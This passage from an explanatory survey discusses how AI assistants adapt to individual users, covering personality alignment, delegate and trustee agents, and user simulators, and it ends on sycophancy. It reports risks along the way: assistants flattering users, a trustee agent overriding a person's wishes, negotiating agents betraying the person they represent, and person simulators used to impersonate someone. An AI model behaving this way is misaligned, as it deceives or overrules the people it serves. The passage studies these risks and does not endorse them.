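None of these studies shows whether adapting to a particular person makes an assistant serve them better over time. Two longer experiments come closer. In *MemUse* (2026), 40 people talked to an AI diary companion between November 2025 and February 2026 and rated each session, while the software randomly varied how much it remembered. But even the condition with the least memory included a summary of earlier conversations, so the study can't compare memory with no memory. *Tailored to you* (2026) includes that comparison, with one group whose assistant starts afresh every session, one whose assistant remembers earlier sessions and one whose assistant begins with the user's survey answers. But it mainly examines whether memory makes people feel closer to the assistant, disclose more or rely on it too much, not whether they get better help.

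A decisive experiment would follow several hundred people for a few months as they used an assistant for whatever they liked, and would include all their requests, not just those where memory matters. For each request, the software would randomly choose between an assistant improved for users in general and the same assistant tailored to that user, with answers of similar length. Sometimes it would tailor the answer to another participant's tastes instead, to measure how much of the benefit comes from fitting the particular user and how much from changes that other users would also like.

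Facts about the user need a separate test, because Jean Pollard would notice at once if her assistant mistook her for an underwater photographer. To run it, the software could switch the assistant's memory off for some requests.

Participants would sometimes compare two answers without knowing how they differed, and would repeat some comparisons later to show how consistent their choices were. The researchers would also measure outcomes that don't depend on whether the participant liked an answer. In Jean's case, they could ask a week later whether she could explain what 45% meant and whether she had called the clinic about her certificate.

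If the first choices in *PRISM-X* carried over to a direct comparison, people would pick the individually tuned model over the pooled one 52.7% of the time. An experiment would need about 2,600 independent judgements for an 80% chance of detecting a preference that slight, and more if each person supplied many of them. With a few hundred judgements, it would most likely fail to detect it.

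## Whether a model of a person is enough to serve that person

Simulation and tailoring overlap more than their separate tests suggest. A reward model fitted to Jean Pollard's comparisons uses the Bradley-Terry formula to predict which of two answers she would choose, so it is a simulation of Jean restricted to one kind of question. A developer can also derive rewards from Jean's twin. If the twin compares answers A and B many times and picks A in 88% of runs, A's reward is higher than B's by ln(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2.

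Developers of simulations want the prediction itself, whereas a tailored assistant uses it to look for the answer with the highest reward, which can be one Jean could never have written. She can tell which of two explanations of an ejection fraction is easier to follow, even though she can't explain it herself. A model of her choices is therefore more useful to an assistant than a model of what she would say.

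But choices also contain mistakes. Suppose a shop takes 20% off a $100 coat and another 20% at the till. Jean adds the percentages and expects to pay $60, but the price is $64 because the second discount applies to $80. Her twin has to output $60 to pass its test, while her assistant should give the correct price, $64. If Jean compares these two answers without checking the arithmetic, she will probably choose $60, so a reward model that predicts her choices well will score the wrong answer higher. Collecting more of her choices won't help, since the model already predicts them correctly.

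### Working back from a mistake to a goal

Inverse reinforcement learning treats behaviour as evidence of what someone is trying to achieve. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. The inverse problem starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Since people slip up, the usual model allows for error:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

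Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

That model covers random mistakes, but Jean's is systematic. Suppose shop A sells the coat for $64 after the two 20% discounts, and shop B sells it for $62 after a single 38% discount. Jean buys it at shop A. The table gives three explanations for this choice and counts each dollar as one unit of value.

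| Explanation | What the coat seems to cost at A and B | Probability that she picks A |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to pay less and calculates correctly | $64 and $62 | 12% |
| She wants to pay less but adds the percentages | $60 and $62 | 88% |
| She would pay $4 extra to shop at A and calculates correctly | $64 and $62 | 88% |

The last two explanations fit equally well but call for opposite advice. A copy of Jean goes back to shop A in either case. An assistant could learn more from a purchase with plain price tags, $64 at shop A and $62 at shop B, because a bargain hunter would pick B 88% of the time and a loyal customer would pick A 88% of the time. But this works only if the assistant considers that Jean might add percentages. Otherwise it will assume from the start that she is loyal to shop A.

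*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) treats the problem as a game between a person and a machine, now known as an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the person's goal, but only the person knows that goal at the start. The machine does best by estimating the goal from the person's behaviour and acting on that estimate, which may mean doing something the person wouldn't have done.

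Asking questions can also help in this game. Under either of the last two explanations, the right shop is worth $2 more to Jean than the wrong one. If the assistant thinks both explanations are equally likely, a guess gains her $1 on average and a truthful answer from her gains the full $2, so it should ask unless she would pay more than $1 to avoid the question. If she then buys something at B with plain price tags, the assistant can be 88% sure that she wants to pay less. A guess now gains her $1.76 on average, so it should ask only if she would pay less than 24 cents to avoid the question. Someone who knows that a machine is learning from them may also do better to show what they want than to do whatever is best for them at that moment.

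All this depends on a realistic model of how people go wrong, which a good simulation can supply. Jean's twin would misread 45% as less than half strength. An assistant that used the twin to predict this mistake would tell Jean straight away that even a healthy heart doesn't reach 100%.

### When the preference itself is the problem

An assistance game still assumes that one reward can represent what a person wants and that the machine should maximise it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute both assumptions in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). One of their objections is that preferences leave out people's reasons. Ryan and colleagues tried to fill this gap by writing personas from comparisons.

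Some values may also not fit on one scale. Suppose Jean can't decide between keeping her job and moving closer to her sister. If the two options had exactly equal rewards, another $500 a year in pay should make her choose the job. Many people would still be undecided, and a single number for each option can't represent that.

Preferences can also be consistent but unacceptable. Suppose Jean, who drives a bus full of children, asks for help hiding her scan result from the bus company. She may have thought it through carefully, and an assistant with a perfect model of her could do exactly what she wants, but doing so could put the children at risk.

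Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should agree on these standards. Pharmacists already work roughly this way. Even when they know a customer well, they aren't obliged to hand over whatever the customer prefers. This seems the stronger objection to relying on a model of the person, since it applies even when the person makes no mistake. But the assistant still has to learn Jean's preferences from her, since no professional standard determines how much cardiology she wants to read. For now, developers also write most of the standards themselves, which was also a problem for the three-tier scheme of limits.

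### An assistant with its user's personality

The aims of simulating a person and serving that person are hardest to separate in *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models*, by Zhu, Weng and colleagues. They want to make assistants more satisfying and trustworthy for each user, but their main test measures how closely a model's answers to a personality questionnaire match a person's.

Their dataset, PAPI, contains answers from 307,313 volunteers who filled in online questionnaires between 1998 and 2019. Their average age was 25, and about 60% were women. They rated how accurately statements such as "make friends easily" described them, on a five-point scale. The software uses each person's answers to a 120-statement questionnaire to predict their answers to a 300-statement one. A further 18,192 people answered 27 questions about the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate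 others), narcissism and psychopathy. The software uses 18 of these answers to predict the other nine. For each dataset, the researchers sorted people into 300 clusters and tested the software on the person closest to the centre of each. This sample covers many kinds of people but leaves out the most unusual ones in every cluster.

The method, personality activation search (PAS), leaves the model's weights alone and edits its activations while it answers, as Chameleon does. It works on attention heads, small components in each layer that carry information between words. First, the model reads statements from the person's questionnaire, some followed by "Yes" and others by "No", and the software records what every head computes. For each head, it then trains a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell the two kinds of example apart:

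p = sigmoid(θ · x)

Here x is the list of numbers from the head, and θ is the list of weights that the probe learns. The probe trains on 60% of the examples, and the software checks it on the other 40%. The software keeps only the heads whose probes were most accurate, and treats each θ as the direction in which to push that head. Whenever the model answers, the software adds a shift to these heads:

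new output = old output + α × σ

The shift σ points in the head's direction, and α sets its strength. Finally, the software searches between 0 and 10 for the α that brings the model's answers closest to the person's. The procedure takes about a sixth of the time of conventional reinforcement learning (PPO) and stores about 1,000 numbers per person, compared with 20 million for the adapter in the earlier example.

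The table shows the average error per question, in points on the five-point scale.

| | Big five traits | Dark triad |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, trained with PPO | 1.52 | 1.88 |
| Llama 3 8B, with the person's answers in the prompt | 1.19 | 1.73 |
| Llama 3 8B, *Personalized Soups* | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| Llama 3 8B, PAS | 0.88 | 1.49 |
| Llama 3 70B, PAS | 0.95 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o, with the person's answers in the prompt | 0.88 | 0.80 |

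PAS clearly beats prompting when both use the same small model. GPT-4o practically ties with PAS on the Big Five traits and has about half its error on the Dark Triad, although Zhu and colleagues say that PAS outperforms it. Someone with access to a stronger model could therefore put the questionnaire in the prompt instead.

An error of 0.88 is hard to judge because the table of results includes neither a trivial baseline nor the participants' own consistency. Suppose someone gives extreme answers to 30% of the statements, moderate ones to 50% and the middle one to the rest. Always choosing the middle answer would give an error of 1.1 (0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 1). The error of that method can't exceed 2 for anyone, and PAS came close to that limit on narcissism, with an error of 1.85.

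The test may also be easier than it looks, because the long questionnaire repeats statements from the short one. In the first version of the paper, Zhu and colleagues say they excluded the repeated statements from a later writing task, but mention no such step for the main test. If they kept the repeated statements in the main test, the software already had the answers to up to 40% of the questions.

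Even a perfect score would only show that the model describes itself as the user would, which can be a poor aim for an assistant. Another experiment in the paper used PAS to make Llama 3 8B either extremely conscientious or the opposite, then tested it on reasoning problems. The conscientious version solved 74.2% of a set of school maths problems and the careless one 72.8%. On questions about dates, they scored 59.3% and 55.9%. The differences are small, but an assistant that faithfully copied a careless user would be slightly worse at helping that user with maths. The conflict between copying users and helping them is clearer with the dark triad, where a model scores better the more closely it matches a manipulative person's answers.

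Zhu and colleagues ask whether an assistant aligned to its user's values is a good assistant, and they answer "Certainly". As evidence, they had evaluators fill in the short questionnaire, used PAS to adapt Llama 3 70B to their answers, and had them compare the adapted model with the original on 300 general prompts. The evaluators preferred the adapted model 38% of the time and the original 31% of the time, and called the rest ties. If these percentages come from 300 judgements, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven.

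The researchers also built a version from each evaluator's answers reversed, and it lost to the original more often than it won (38% against 29%). This is a useful control that most studies of tailoring lack. But most people describe themselves as fairly agreeable and conscientious, so reversing their answers tends to produce a rude and careless assistant that nobody would like. As in the PReF experiment, a version tailored to someone else would have been a better test.

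### Whether people want assistants like themselves

In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) tested this with 1,000 people in the UK. Each participant spent three to five minutes discussing one of five topics, such as higher taxes for the rich or experiments on animals, with a version of GPT-5. The researchers instructed the model to be extroverted or introverted and to argue for or against the proposal, choosing both at random. They had already measured participants' extroversion and opinions.

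The table shows how many standard deviations a rating changed when the match between participant and assistant rose by one standard deviation.

| Rating of the assistant | Matching opinion | Matching extroversion |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +0.19 | −0.06 |
| Trust | +0.22 | −0.07 |
| Satisfaction | +0.16 | −0.05 |

People gave modestly higher ratings to assistants that shared their opinions. Matching the assistant's personality to the user's had no effect or a slightly negative one. Introverts and extroverts liked the extroverted assistant equally, but introverts liked the introverted one less than extroverts did. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may have found it tiring to keep the conversation going without the assistant's help.

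The preference for agreement is a weak reason to build assistants that agree, because the participants had no task for which agreement could be useful. They also rated assistants that agreed with them as more persuasive, but changed their minds more after talking to one that disagreed. Part of this larger change may be a statistical artefact, because people who express strong opinions on one questionnaire tend to give milder answers on the next, which can look like being persuaded by the assistant that disagreed. The experiment could not measure this effect because no group answered twice without a conversation in between.

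A study with a practical task seems at first to favour similarity. Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Vibe Check*, had 150 people in the US plan a day in New York with GPT-4o. A third of them got a version with low levels of all five personality traits, a third got medium levels and a third got high levels. The researchers measured similarity by comparing the five trait scores of the person (P) and the assistant (C), each from 1 to 5:

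similarity = 1 − √(Σ(P − C)²) / √80

Similarity is 1 for identical profiles and 0 for opposite extremes. It correlated with all six of the participants' ratings, including trust and likeability, with coefficients between 0.23 and 0.30.

But the medium assistant resembled most people. If Jean scored 4 for openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and 3 for extroversion and emotional stability, her similarity would be 0.81 to the medium assistant, 0.63 to the high one and 0.34 to the low one. The medium assistant also got the best ratings, but people might have liked it for reasons unrelated to resemblance, just as they might have disliked the low one for being uncurious, careless, withdrawn, disagreeable and anxious. Once Rahman and Desai accounted for which version people had used, similarity explained only another 2.5% of the variation in trust, which was barely significant, and had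 no significant effect on ratings of intelligence, enjoyment, likeability or willingness to use the assistant again. The sample was too small to rule out modest effects. As in *PRISM-X*, most of the improvement came from a change that suited people in general.

### Acting in someone's name

Resemblance matters more when an assistant acts as a delegate, voting, negotiating or replying on someone's behalf. If Jean's assistant answers a message from her sister, the reply should say what Jean would want to say, preferably in words she would use. In *Habermolt* (2026), a platform for group deliberation, each user's agent builds a memory by interviewing the user. The agent then writes an opinion on the user's behalf and ranks possible group statements, with or without further direction.

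How closely must a delegate copy the person? Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that copying is the wrong standard. It is too strict because a representative doesn't need to reproduce someone's spelling mistakes. It is also too lenient, because small differences in what a representative says can build up over several rounds of discussion. They look at the outcome instead:

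loss = difference between the expected payoff when people speak for themselves and when their representatives speak for them

A good representative keeps this loss small under every decision procedure it might face. Exact copies provably always meet this standard, and other representatives can too, as long as they differ from the person only in ways that don't affect the result.

Jarrett and colleagues tried this on records of 2,290 people in the UK who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, a language model drafted a statement for the group, each person criticised the draft, and the model revised it. The representatives stood in for people only at the criticism step. The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters on 1,828 of the participants and tested them on the other 462, who had discussed different questions.

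In one example, a participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. Before training, the larger model's response expressed doubt that there should be a tax at all. After training, its response agreed with the draft and added that the tax shouldn't be so severe that rich people left. The smaller model's response after training agreed with the draft without adding this concern.

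When trained representatives replaced one person or the whole group, the final statements had about the same payoff as the originals. Untrained representatives led to noticeably lower payoffs. When a judge model compared the new statements with the originals, the weakest representatives fell 13% short of the best possible score with one person replaced and 30% short with everyone replaced.

These results are encouraging, but the task was fairly easy. The representative could read what the person had just written on the same question, and a model, rather than the participants, estimated the payoffs. The standard also has a weakness when only one person uses a representative. Jarrett and colleagues observed that the drafting model tends to ignore criticism that is very different from everyone else's. If Jean were the only dissenter in her group, a representative that misstated her view might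 leave the outcome unchanged and pass the test, even though she would have good reason to complain. The researchers intend their representatives for simulating decisions, and say they don't advocate them as substitutes for human accountability.

An agent that negotiates for someone needs a different mix of likeness and skill. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) points out that someone who hands over a dispute about a medical bill gives the agent authority to bind them, private information and a stake in the outcome. Most negotiation benchmarks measure only how often agents reach a deal and how much they gain, so an agent could score well while betraying the person it represents. If Jean gives in as soon as a clerk says no and mentions her heart condition to anyone who asks, an exact copy would do both. A good delegate would share her idea of a fair settlement but bargain better than she does.

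Cases are harder when the delegate might disagree with the person about what to aim for. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) borrows a distinction from political theory. A strict delegate imitates the choices someone has made, whereas a trustee maximises a reward meant to capture the person's true welfare, even against their short-term preferences. The paper compares the trustee approach with the older idea of aligning AI with the values people would hold if they were better informed and had thought for longer. If Jean would vote against a clinic because she wrongly believes it will raise her taxes, a strict delegate votes against it and a trustee may vote for it.

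The trustee looks better in that example because the belief is false. But nobody can observe how Jean would vote if she were better informed, so the trustee has to guess, and its guess may reflect the model's leanings more than hers. People also don't always want a representative to put their own welfare first. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) describes interviews about an agent that would make medical decisions for people who could no longer speak for themselves. One participant cared more about the emotional effect on her loved ones than about her own outcome, so a trustee that maximised her welfare could overrule her wishes.

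People may want help with their arguments without giving up control of their position. A questionnaire in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) asks people whether they are excited that an agent could argue for their position better than they could, and how important it is to them that the agent changes its mind only when they would. An agent can satisfy both wishes by telling the person about new facts instead of acting on those facts itself. Jean's agent could tell her that the clinic won't affect her taxes and ask whether she still wants to vote against it.

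That isn't possible when someone is unconscious, and having an agent ask about each of a hundred small decisions defeats the purpose of using one. For those cases, developers would need to test in advance whether people endorse what their agents do. The experiments with swapped preferences suggest that showing Jean a decision and asking whether she agrees is a weak test. It would be better to give her the facts, let her decide before she sees the agent's choice, and then compare the two decisions.

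## Simulated users for training and testing assistants

Developers often train or test an assistant with a user simulator, a model that plays the user's side of the conversation. Over a whole conversation, an assistant has to cope with users who explain themselves badly, change their minds and lose patience. Few people would hold thousands of conversations with a half-trained assistant to help it learn to do this.

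Training and testing assistants with simulated users is the most direct way simulation can help tailor them. But most simulators imitate users in general, and evidence that they work doesn't automatically apply to a simulator of a specific person such as Jean Pollard.

### One round of training

The procedure in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) starts from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The letter in these steps is an invented example.

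1. A language model reads a real conversation and summarises what the user wanted, such as a short, friendly letter asking a manager for different shifts. The simulator receives this goal, but the assistant doesn't.
2. The user's side opens with "need a letter to my boss about shifts". The assistant has to guess the rest or ask.
3. The simulator responds to the assistant's draft, perhaps with "too formal". They take turns until the simulator ends the conversation or has had five turns.
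4. Two judge models receive the goal and the whole conversation, and each scores the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The average is the reward.
5. The software runs five conversations from the same starting point and updates the assistant's weights according to how their scores compare.

The update uses an algorithm called GRPO, which gives each conversation an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

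If the five conversations score 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the update makes the assistant's replies in the last two more probable and those in the first two less probable.

Because the reward covers the whole conversation, a question that delays the letter by a turn can still increase the reward if it improves the letter. Training on single replies gives an assistant little reason to ask. A full run took about 300 training steps of 320 simulated conversations each, or nearly 100,000 in total.

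### Changing only the simulator

To measure how much a better simulator helps, Suh and colleagues trained several copies of a small 3-billion-parameter assistant. They kept the judges and algorithm the same and changed only the simulator. The most basic simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to play a user who is vague and makes mistakes. Another was the same model fine-tuned on the users' messages from about 270,000 WildChat conversations.

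They then had 283 people write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two assistants side by side. At each of at least five turns, participants chose the better reply, and the conversation continued from there.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against the role-player, compared with the initial assistant | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9% |
| Trained against the fine-tuned simulator, compared with the initial assistant | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8% |
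| Trained against the fine-tuned simulator, compared with trained against the role-player | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1% |

Training against the role-player made no clear difference to participants, although the interval includes gains of a few points. Training against the fine-tuned simulator helped. Participants who preferred the assistant trained this way often called its replies more natural or more comprehensive, and some who rejected it found them too long.

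Another difference between the simulators was that the role-player invented its opening messages, whereas conversations with the fine-tuned simulator began with real ones. The human study can't separate the effects of the two differences, but a second test can. It uses WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations, each with a checklist of what a good next reply should do. Judge models checked each assistant's replies against these checklists.

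| What the assistant trained against | Win rate against the initial assistant | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the initial assistant) | – | 51.1% |
| Role-player | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-player with real opening messages | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| The same, with varied personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned simulator with real opening messages | 68.4% | 61.5% |
| Real conversations, one reply at a time, with no simulator | 67.9% | 61.0% |

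Checklist scores were 7.9 points higher with the fine-tuned simulator than with the basic role-player. Real opening messages account for 3.0 of those points and fine-tuning for the other 4.9. Personas describing behaviour, such as impatience or careless typing, added about one point, which is within the margin of error.

The benefits were greatest in creative writing, role-playing and editing, where success depends on what the user wants. In maths and coding, the two simulators made no significant difference.

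Larger role-players didn't help significantly. When Suh and colleagues replaced the 14-billion-parameter role-player with a newer 32-billion-parameter model, the assistant's win rate over the initial version rose only from 61.3% to 63.3%. With fine-tuned simulators, moving from 7 to 14 billion parameters made little difference, but the win rate rose to 75.0% at 32 billion. This is apparently because a larger model learns more from real messages when it is fine-tuned, whereas a larger role-player only becomes more fluent.

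The last row of the table weakens the case for simulators, because an assistant trained on real conversations without a simulator did as well on WildBench as the one trained against the fine-tuned simulator. WildBench favours training without a simulator, since both involve writing one reply to a fixed conversation. In whole conversations with simulated users, the assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator scored about one to two points higher out of 100. But no participants compared these two assistants, so it is unclear whether training with simulated conversations improves the assistant in ways people would notice.

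### Practising on the wrong users

The weak result for the role-player is a case of distribution shift, in which a system faces different situations in use than in training. Role-players write tidy, cooperative messages, so an assistant trained with them gets good at tidy conversations but rarely encounters a user who skips a step or gets annoyed.

Suh and colleagues showed this by pairing each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained against. They also built a second fine-tuned simulator from later WildChat conversations, which involved different ChatGPT models. The scores are the judges' ratings out of 100.

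| What the assistant trained against | Tested with the role-player | Tested with the fine-tuned simulator | Tested with the second fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-player with real openings and personas | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

All three trained assistants look equally good when tested with the role-player. A developer who tested only with the simulator used in training would see a 20-point gain, even though people hardly noticed it.

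The problem also grows during a conversation. When talking to the fine-tuned simulator, an assistant trained against it and one trained against a role-player both did worse in longer conversations, but the one trained against the role-player fell further behind. Its weak replies lead to confused or irritated messages from the simulated user, which are even less like the messages it was trained on.

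Fine-tuned simulators have a similar weakness. The one trained on WildChat learned how people respond to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As training changes the assistant, it writes replies that no WildChat user received, and the simulator's reactions may become unrealistic. One remedy is to start from the middle of a real conversation and simulate only the next turn or two, but this gives the assistant less chance to learn habits that help later in a conversation, such as asking questions. Another is to periodically collect new conversations with real people and retrain the simulator, which brings back some of the cost that simulation was meant to avoid.

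### Why a good assistant makes a poor user

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained the kind of simulator that Suh and colleagues later adopted. Their model, UserLM-8b, learned from 343,951 WildChat conversations to write the user's next message, instead of the assistant's as a chatbot does. Its input was a general goal and the conversation so far. A special marker in the training data showed where each real user left, so the model also learned when to stop.

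Training a simulated user worked better from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, than from a chatbot. Chatbots have learned to be helpful, and this is hard to switch off with an instruction. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, gave an answer 61% of the time, while UserLM-8b did so 6% of the time. GPT-4o also almost never ended a conversation at the right point. On average, an AI-text detector rated real users' messages 90% likely to be human-written, compared with 80% for UserLM-8b's and 3% for GPT-4o's.

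Results from Naous and colleagues suggest that making a chatbot more capable doesn't by itself make it better at simulating users, which agrees with what Suh and colleagues found about larger role-players. Naous and colleagues go further and conclude that better assistants make worse simulators, but they compared only two pairs of chatbots. The smaller GPT-4o mini stayed in the user's role more reliably than GPT-4o but did worse on some other measures.

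### Grading an assistant without people

A simulator that is too cooperative also makes an assistant look better than it is. Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o help simulated users with 65 maths and programming tasks. The assistant succeeded 74.6% of the time when GPT-4o also played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.

They consider the lower figure more realistic, but no real people attempted the same tasks. Some of the drop may come from UserLM-8b's own faults. It revealed less of the task information and often added demands that weren't in the task, such as a ban on certain built-in functions. Real users do both, but nobody measured whether they do so as often.

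*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real users with 31 simulators on τ-bench, which tests whether agents can use software tools to handle requests such as those from a shop's customers. The simulated users created an "easy mode" that inflated the agents' success rates. They also gave uniformly positive feedback, whereas real users expressed dissatisfaction when they had reason to.

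A simulator could still be useful if it ranked assistants in the same order as people do. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants. In each conversation, one person got help from one assistant with a maths problem or with writing a document, then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users in new conversations with the same assistants, and a model rated those conversations.

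For each task, the researchers sorted the conversations into 27 groups by assistant and by difficulty level or document type. They compared the average human and simulated ratings across the groups.

| | Correlation without user profiles | Correlation with user profiles | Cost of a human conversation | Cost of a simulated one with a profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths tutoring | 0.61 | 0.77 | $5.33 | $0.09 |
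| Writing a document | 0.55 | 0.70 | $6.50 | $0.10 |

The profiles described how a person wrote and behaved, such as whether they asked for clarification or how they gave feedback. For tutoring, a profile of the person's behaviour in conversation worked best. For documents, including their background and preferences also helped. Much of the improvement in realism came from shorter messages. In tutoring, people's messages averaged 16 words, while the simulator's averaged 90 without a profile and 24 with one.

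These correlations are high enough for a first comparison of assistants, but they probably overstate how well the method would work for new users. Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from the same conversation that the simulator then imitated. A developer simulating a user who hasn't had that conversation yet would have to rely on older and less relevant information.

The result also concerns group averages, and people often disagreed about the same assistant. Among 34 pairs of people who got help from the same assistant with the same maths problem, 56% gave ratings more than one point apart. A simulator could therefore rank nine assistants well but predict poorly which one Jean would prefer.

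Rankings based on close scores deserve little trust. When the researchers tested 18 assistants with their best simulators, all but one assistant scored between 8.8 and 9.1 on document conversations.

### Imitating a particular person

Two projects from 2026 train simulators of real individuals on each person's past writing. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *HumanLM* that training a model to copy someone's wording teaches it the wrong things. For example, if a man who uses a lot of emojis comments on a news report about a wildfire, a model trained to reproduce his text may learn the emojis but take the opposite position to his on the government's response.

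Their method has the model state what the person probably believes, wants, feels and values, what position they take and how they tend to communicate. A judge model compares each statement with the person's real comment, and reinforcement learning rewards the accurate ones. Scoring only the finished comment would be less informative, because the score might not show whether the opinion or the tone was wrong.

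The researchers collected 216,000 responses from 26,000 people, including book reviews, political comments and emails, and used one part for training and another for testing. HumanLM scored an average of 13.2 out of 100 for matching the content of the real response, compared with 10.4 for the best alternative. Both scores are low, which shows how hard it is to predict what one person will write. Predicting which option a person will pick in a survey, as digital twins do, is much easier.

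In a live test, 111 people described their values and style, wrote a response to a Reddit post and compared it with three simulated ones. HumanLM's response was the one 41.4% of them found most similar to their own, against 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two models. Some of this similarity may reflect widely shared opinions rather than individual ones, however, because many readers of a post about a family quarrel will side with the same person.

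Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, object to matching the real response at all, since the same person could have said many other things. In their method, Turing-RL, a judge model receives the person's earlier messages and two replies, one real and one generated. It gives a score s from 1 (the real reply is clearly the person's) to 7 (the generated one is). The reward is

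r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

A score of 4, which means the judge can't tell, earns 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. Without this cap, the model could gain by exaggerating whatever the judge associates with humans, until its messages looked more human than real ones. This happened in early experiments.

They then gave 360 people the same kind of choice. Participants picked Turing-RL's message over the real one 57% of the time on PRISM conversations and 50% of the time on Reddit, where 50% is the rate expected from guessing. They picked messages from a model trained to match the content of the real response 50% of the time on PRISM and 52% on Reddit.

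The 57% is an odd success, because the imitation seemed more like the user than the real user did. It also doesn't show that the model predicted what the user said. In one of the study's comparisons, the similarity to the real message was only 4.7% for chat and 3.3% for Reddit. In one example, the real user changed the subject, while Turing-RL asked a sensible follow-up question.

Plausible simulated messages may be enough for training a general assistant, which mainly needs practice with a realistic range of reactions. Training an assistant for one person also requires the messages to match what that person would say. If Jean's simulator produces a plausible request for reassurance about her scan when Jean would have asked what 45% means, the assistant learns to comfort her when she wants an explanation.

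Wang and colleagues leave to future work whether their simulators can make assistants more personal. They also warn that a model trained to be indistinguishable from a particular person is well suited to impersonating that person, for instance in a message asking a relative for money.

### When an assistant learns the simulator's stereotypes

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* goes further towards tailoring, but uses invented people. Its assistant makes suggestions without being asked, such as reminders, so it has to learn when each user would welcome them. GPT-4.1 played 1,000 personas from a collection based on US census statistics. It wrote a week of activities for each persona, reacted to the assistant's suggestions as that person and explained the preferences behind the reactions. This produced about 100,000 training examples for a small model that can run on a phone. The assistant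 then adapts to its actual user by editing its activations in response to feedback.

Training and testing an assistant with the same simulator can be circular. A persona contains someone's age, job and habits, and the simulator has to fill in their preferences. If it does so from stereotypes, the assistant learns those stereotypes and then scores well on the test for following them.

Suppose that 60% of bus drivers over 60 want plain words and 40% want technical detail, but a simulator portrays 90% of them as wanting plain words. A suitable answer scores 10 points and an unsuitable one scores 0. Asking the user first always leads to a suitable answer but loses 2 points for the extra effort.

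| What the assistant does | Average score with simulated drivers | Average score with real drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses plain words | 9 | 6 |
| Asks first | 8 | 8 |

Training against the simulator teaches the assistant not to ask, which is the wrong policy for real drivers. Jean would never notice because she happens to like plain words, but a colleague who used to be a cardiac nurse would get an unsuitable answer every time.

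Adding personas may stop helping at some point if the same model fills in all their preferences. In the study, increasing the number of training personas from 10 to 100 improved the assistant, but a further increase to 1,000 didn't. The researchers suspect that the extra personas mostly repeated existing preferences. They also warn that generated personas may link demographics to behaviour in stereotyped ways.

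Replacing the simulator shows how much the results depend on it. The table gives the share of moments when the assistant correctly chose to speak or stay silent, and the simulated users' rating of its interactions, from 0 to 1.

| Model playing the users | Correct timing | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, which also generated the training data | 88% | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 0.62 |

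The assistant was the same in all three rows. The users simulated by Llama rated it highest, although it timed its suggestions worst for them. The researchers therefore use such scores to compare methods, not to estimate how much real users would benefit. Testing with several simulators can reveal when an assistant has learned one model's quirks, but not when it has learned a stereotype that all the models share.

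The tests with real people are inconclusive. The 34 participants preferred the personalised reply in most comparisons, but they all chose from the same set of 40 prepared pairs, so the replies weren't tailored to their own preferences.

In a second experiment, the same people each had ten interactions with an assistant that always adapted to their feedback, adapted only every other time, or never adapted. The assistant that always adapted got the highest average ratings for trust, comfort and satisfaction. This is closer to a test of tailoring, but each group had only about 11 people, so the researchers treat the result as descriptive.

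Real data about a person can break the circle, just as fine-tuning on real messages did for users in general. One person rarely supplies enough messages to train a simulator from scratch, so Naous and colleagues suggest starting from a general user model and fine-tuning it for narrower groups. But none of these studies trained an assistant against a simulation of a real person and then had that person use the assistant. Until someone does, simulated users are more useful for training general skills, such as when to ask a question and how to handle a vague request, than for working out what Jean wants.

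## Whether adapting to users makes assistants agree with them

An assistant that did work out what Jean Pollard wants might find that she likes to be told she is right. Sycophancy means putting agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy or sound judgement, and personal information can help an assistant win a user's approval this way.

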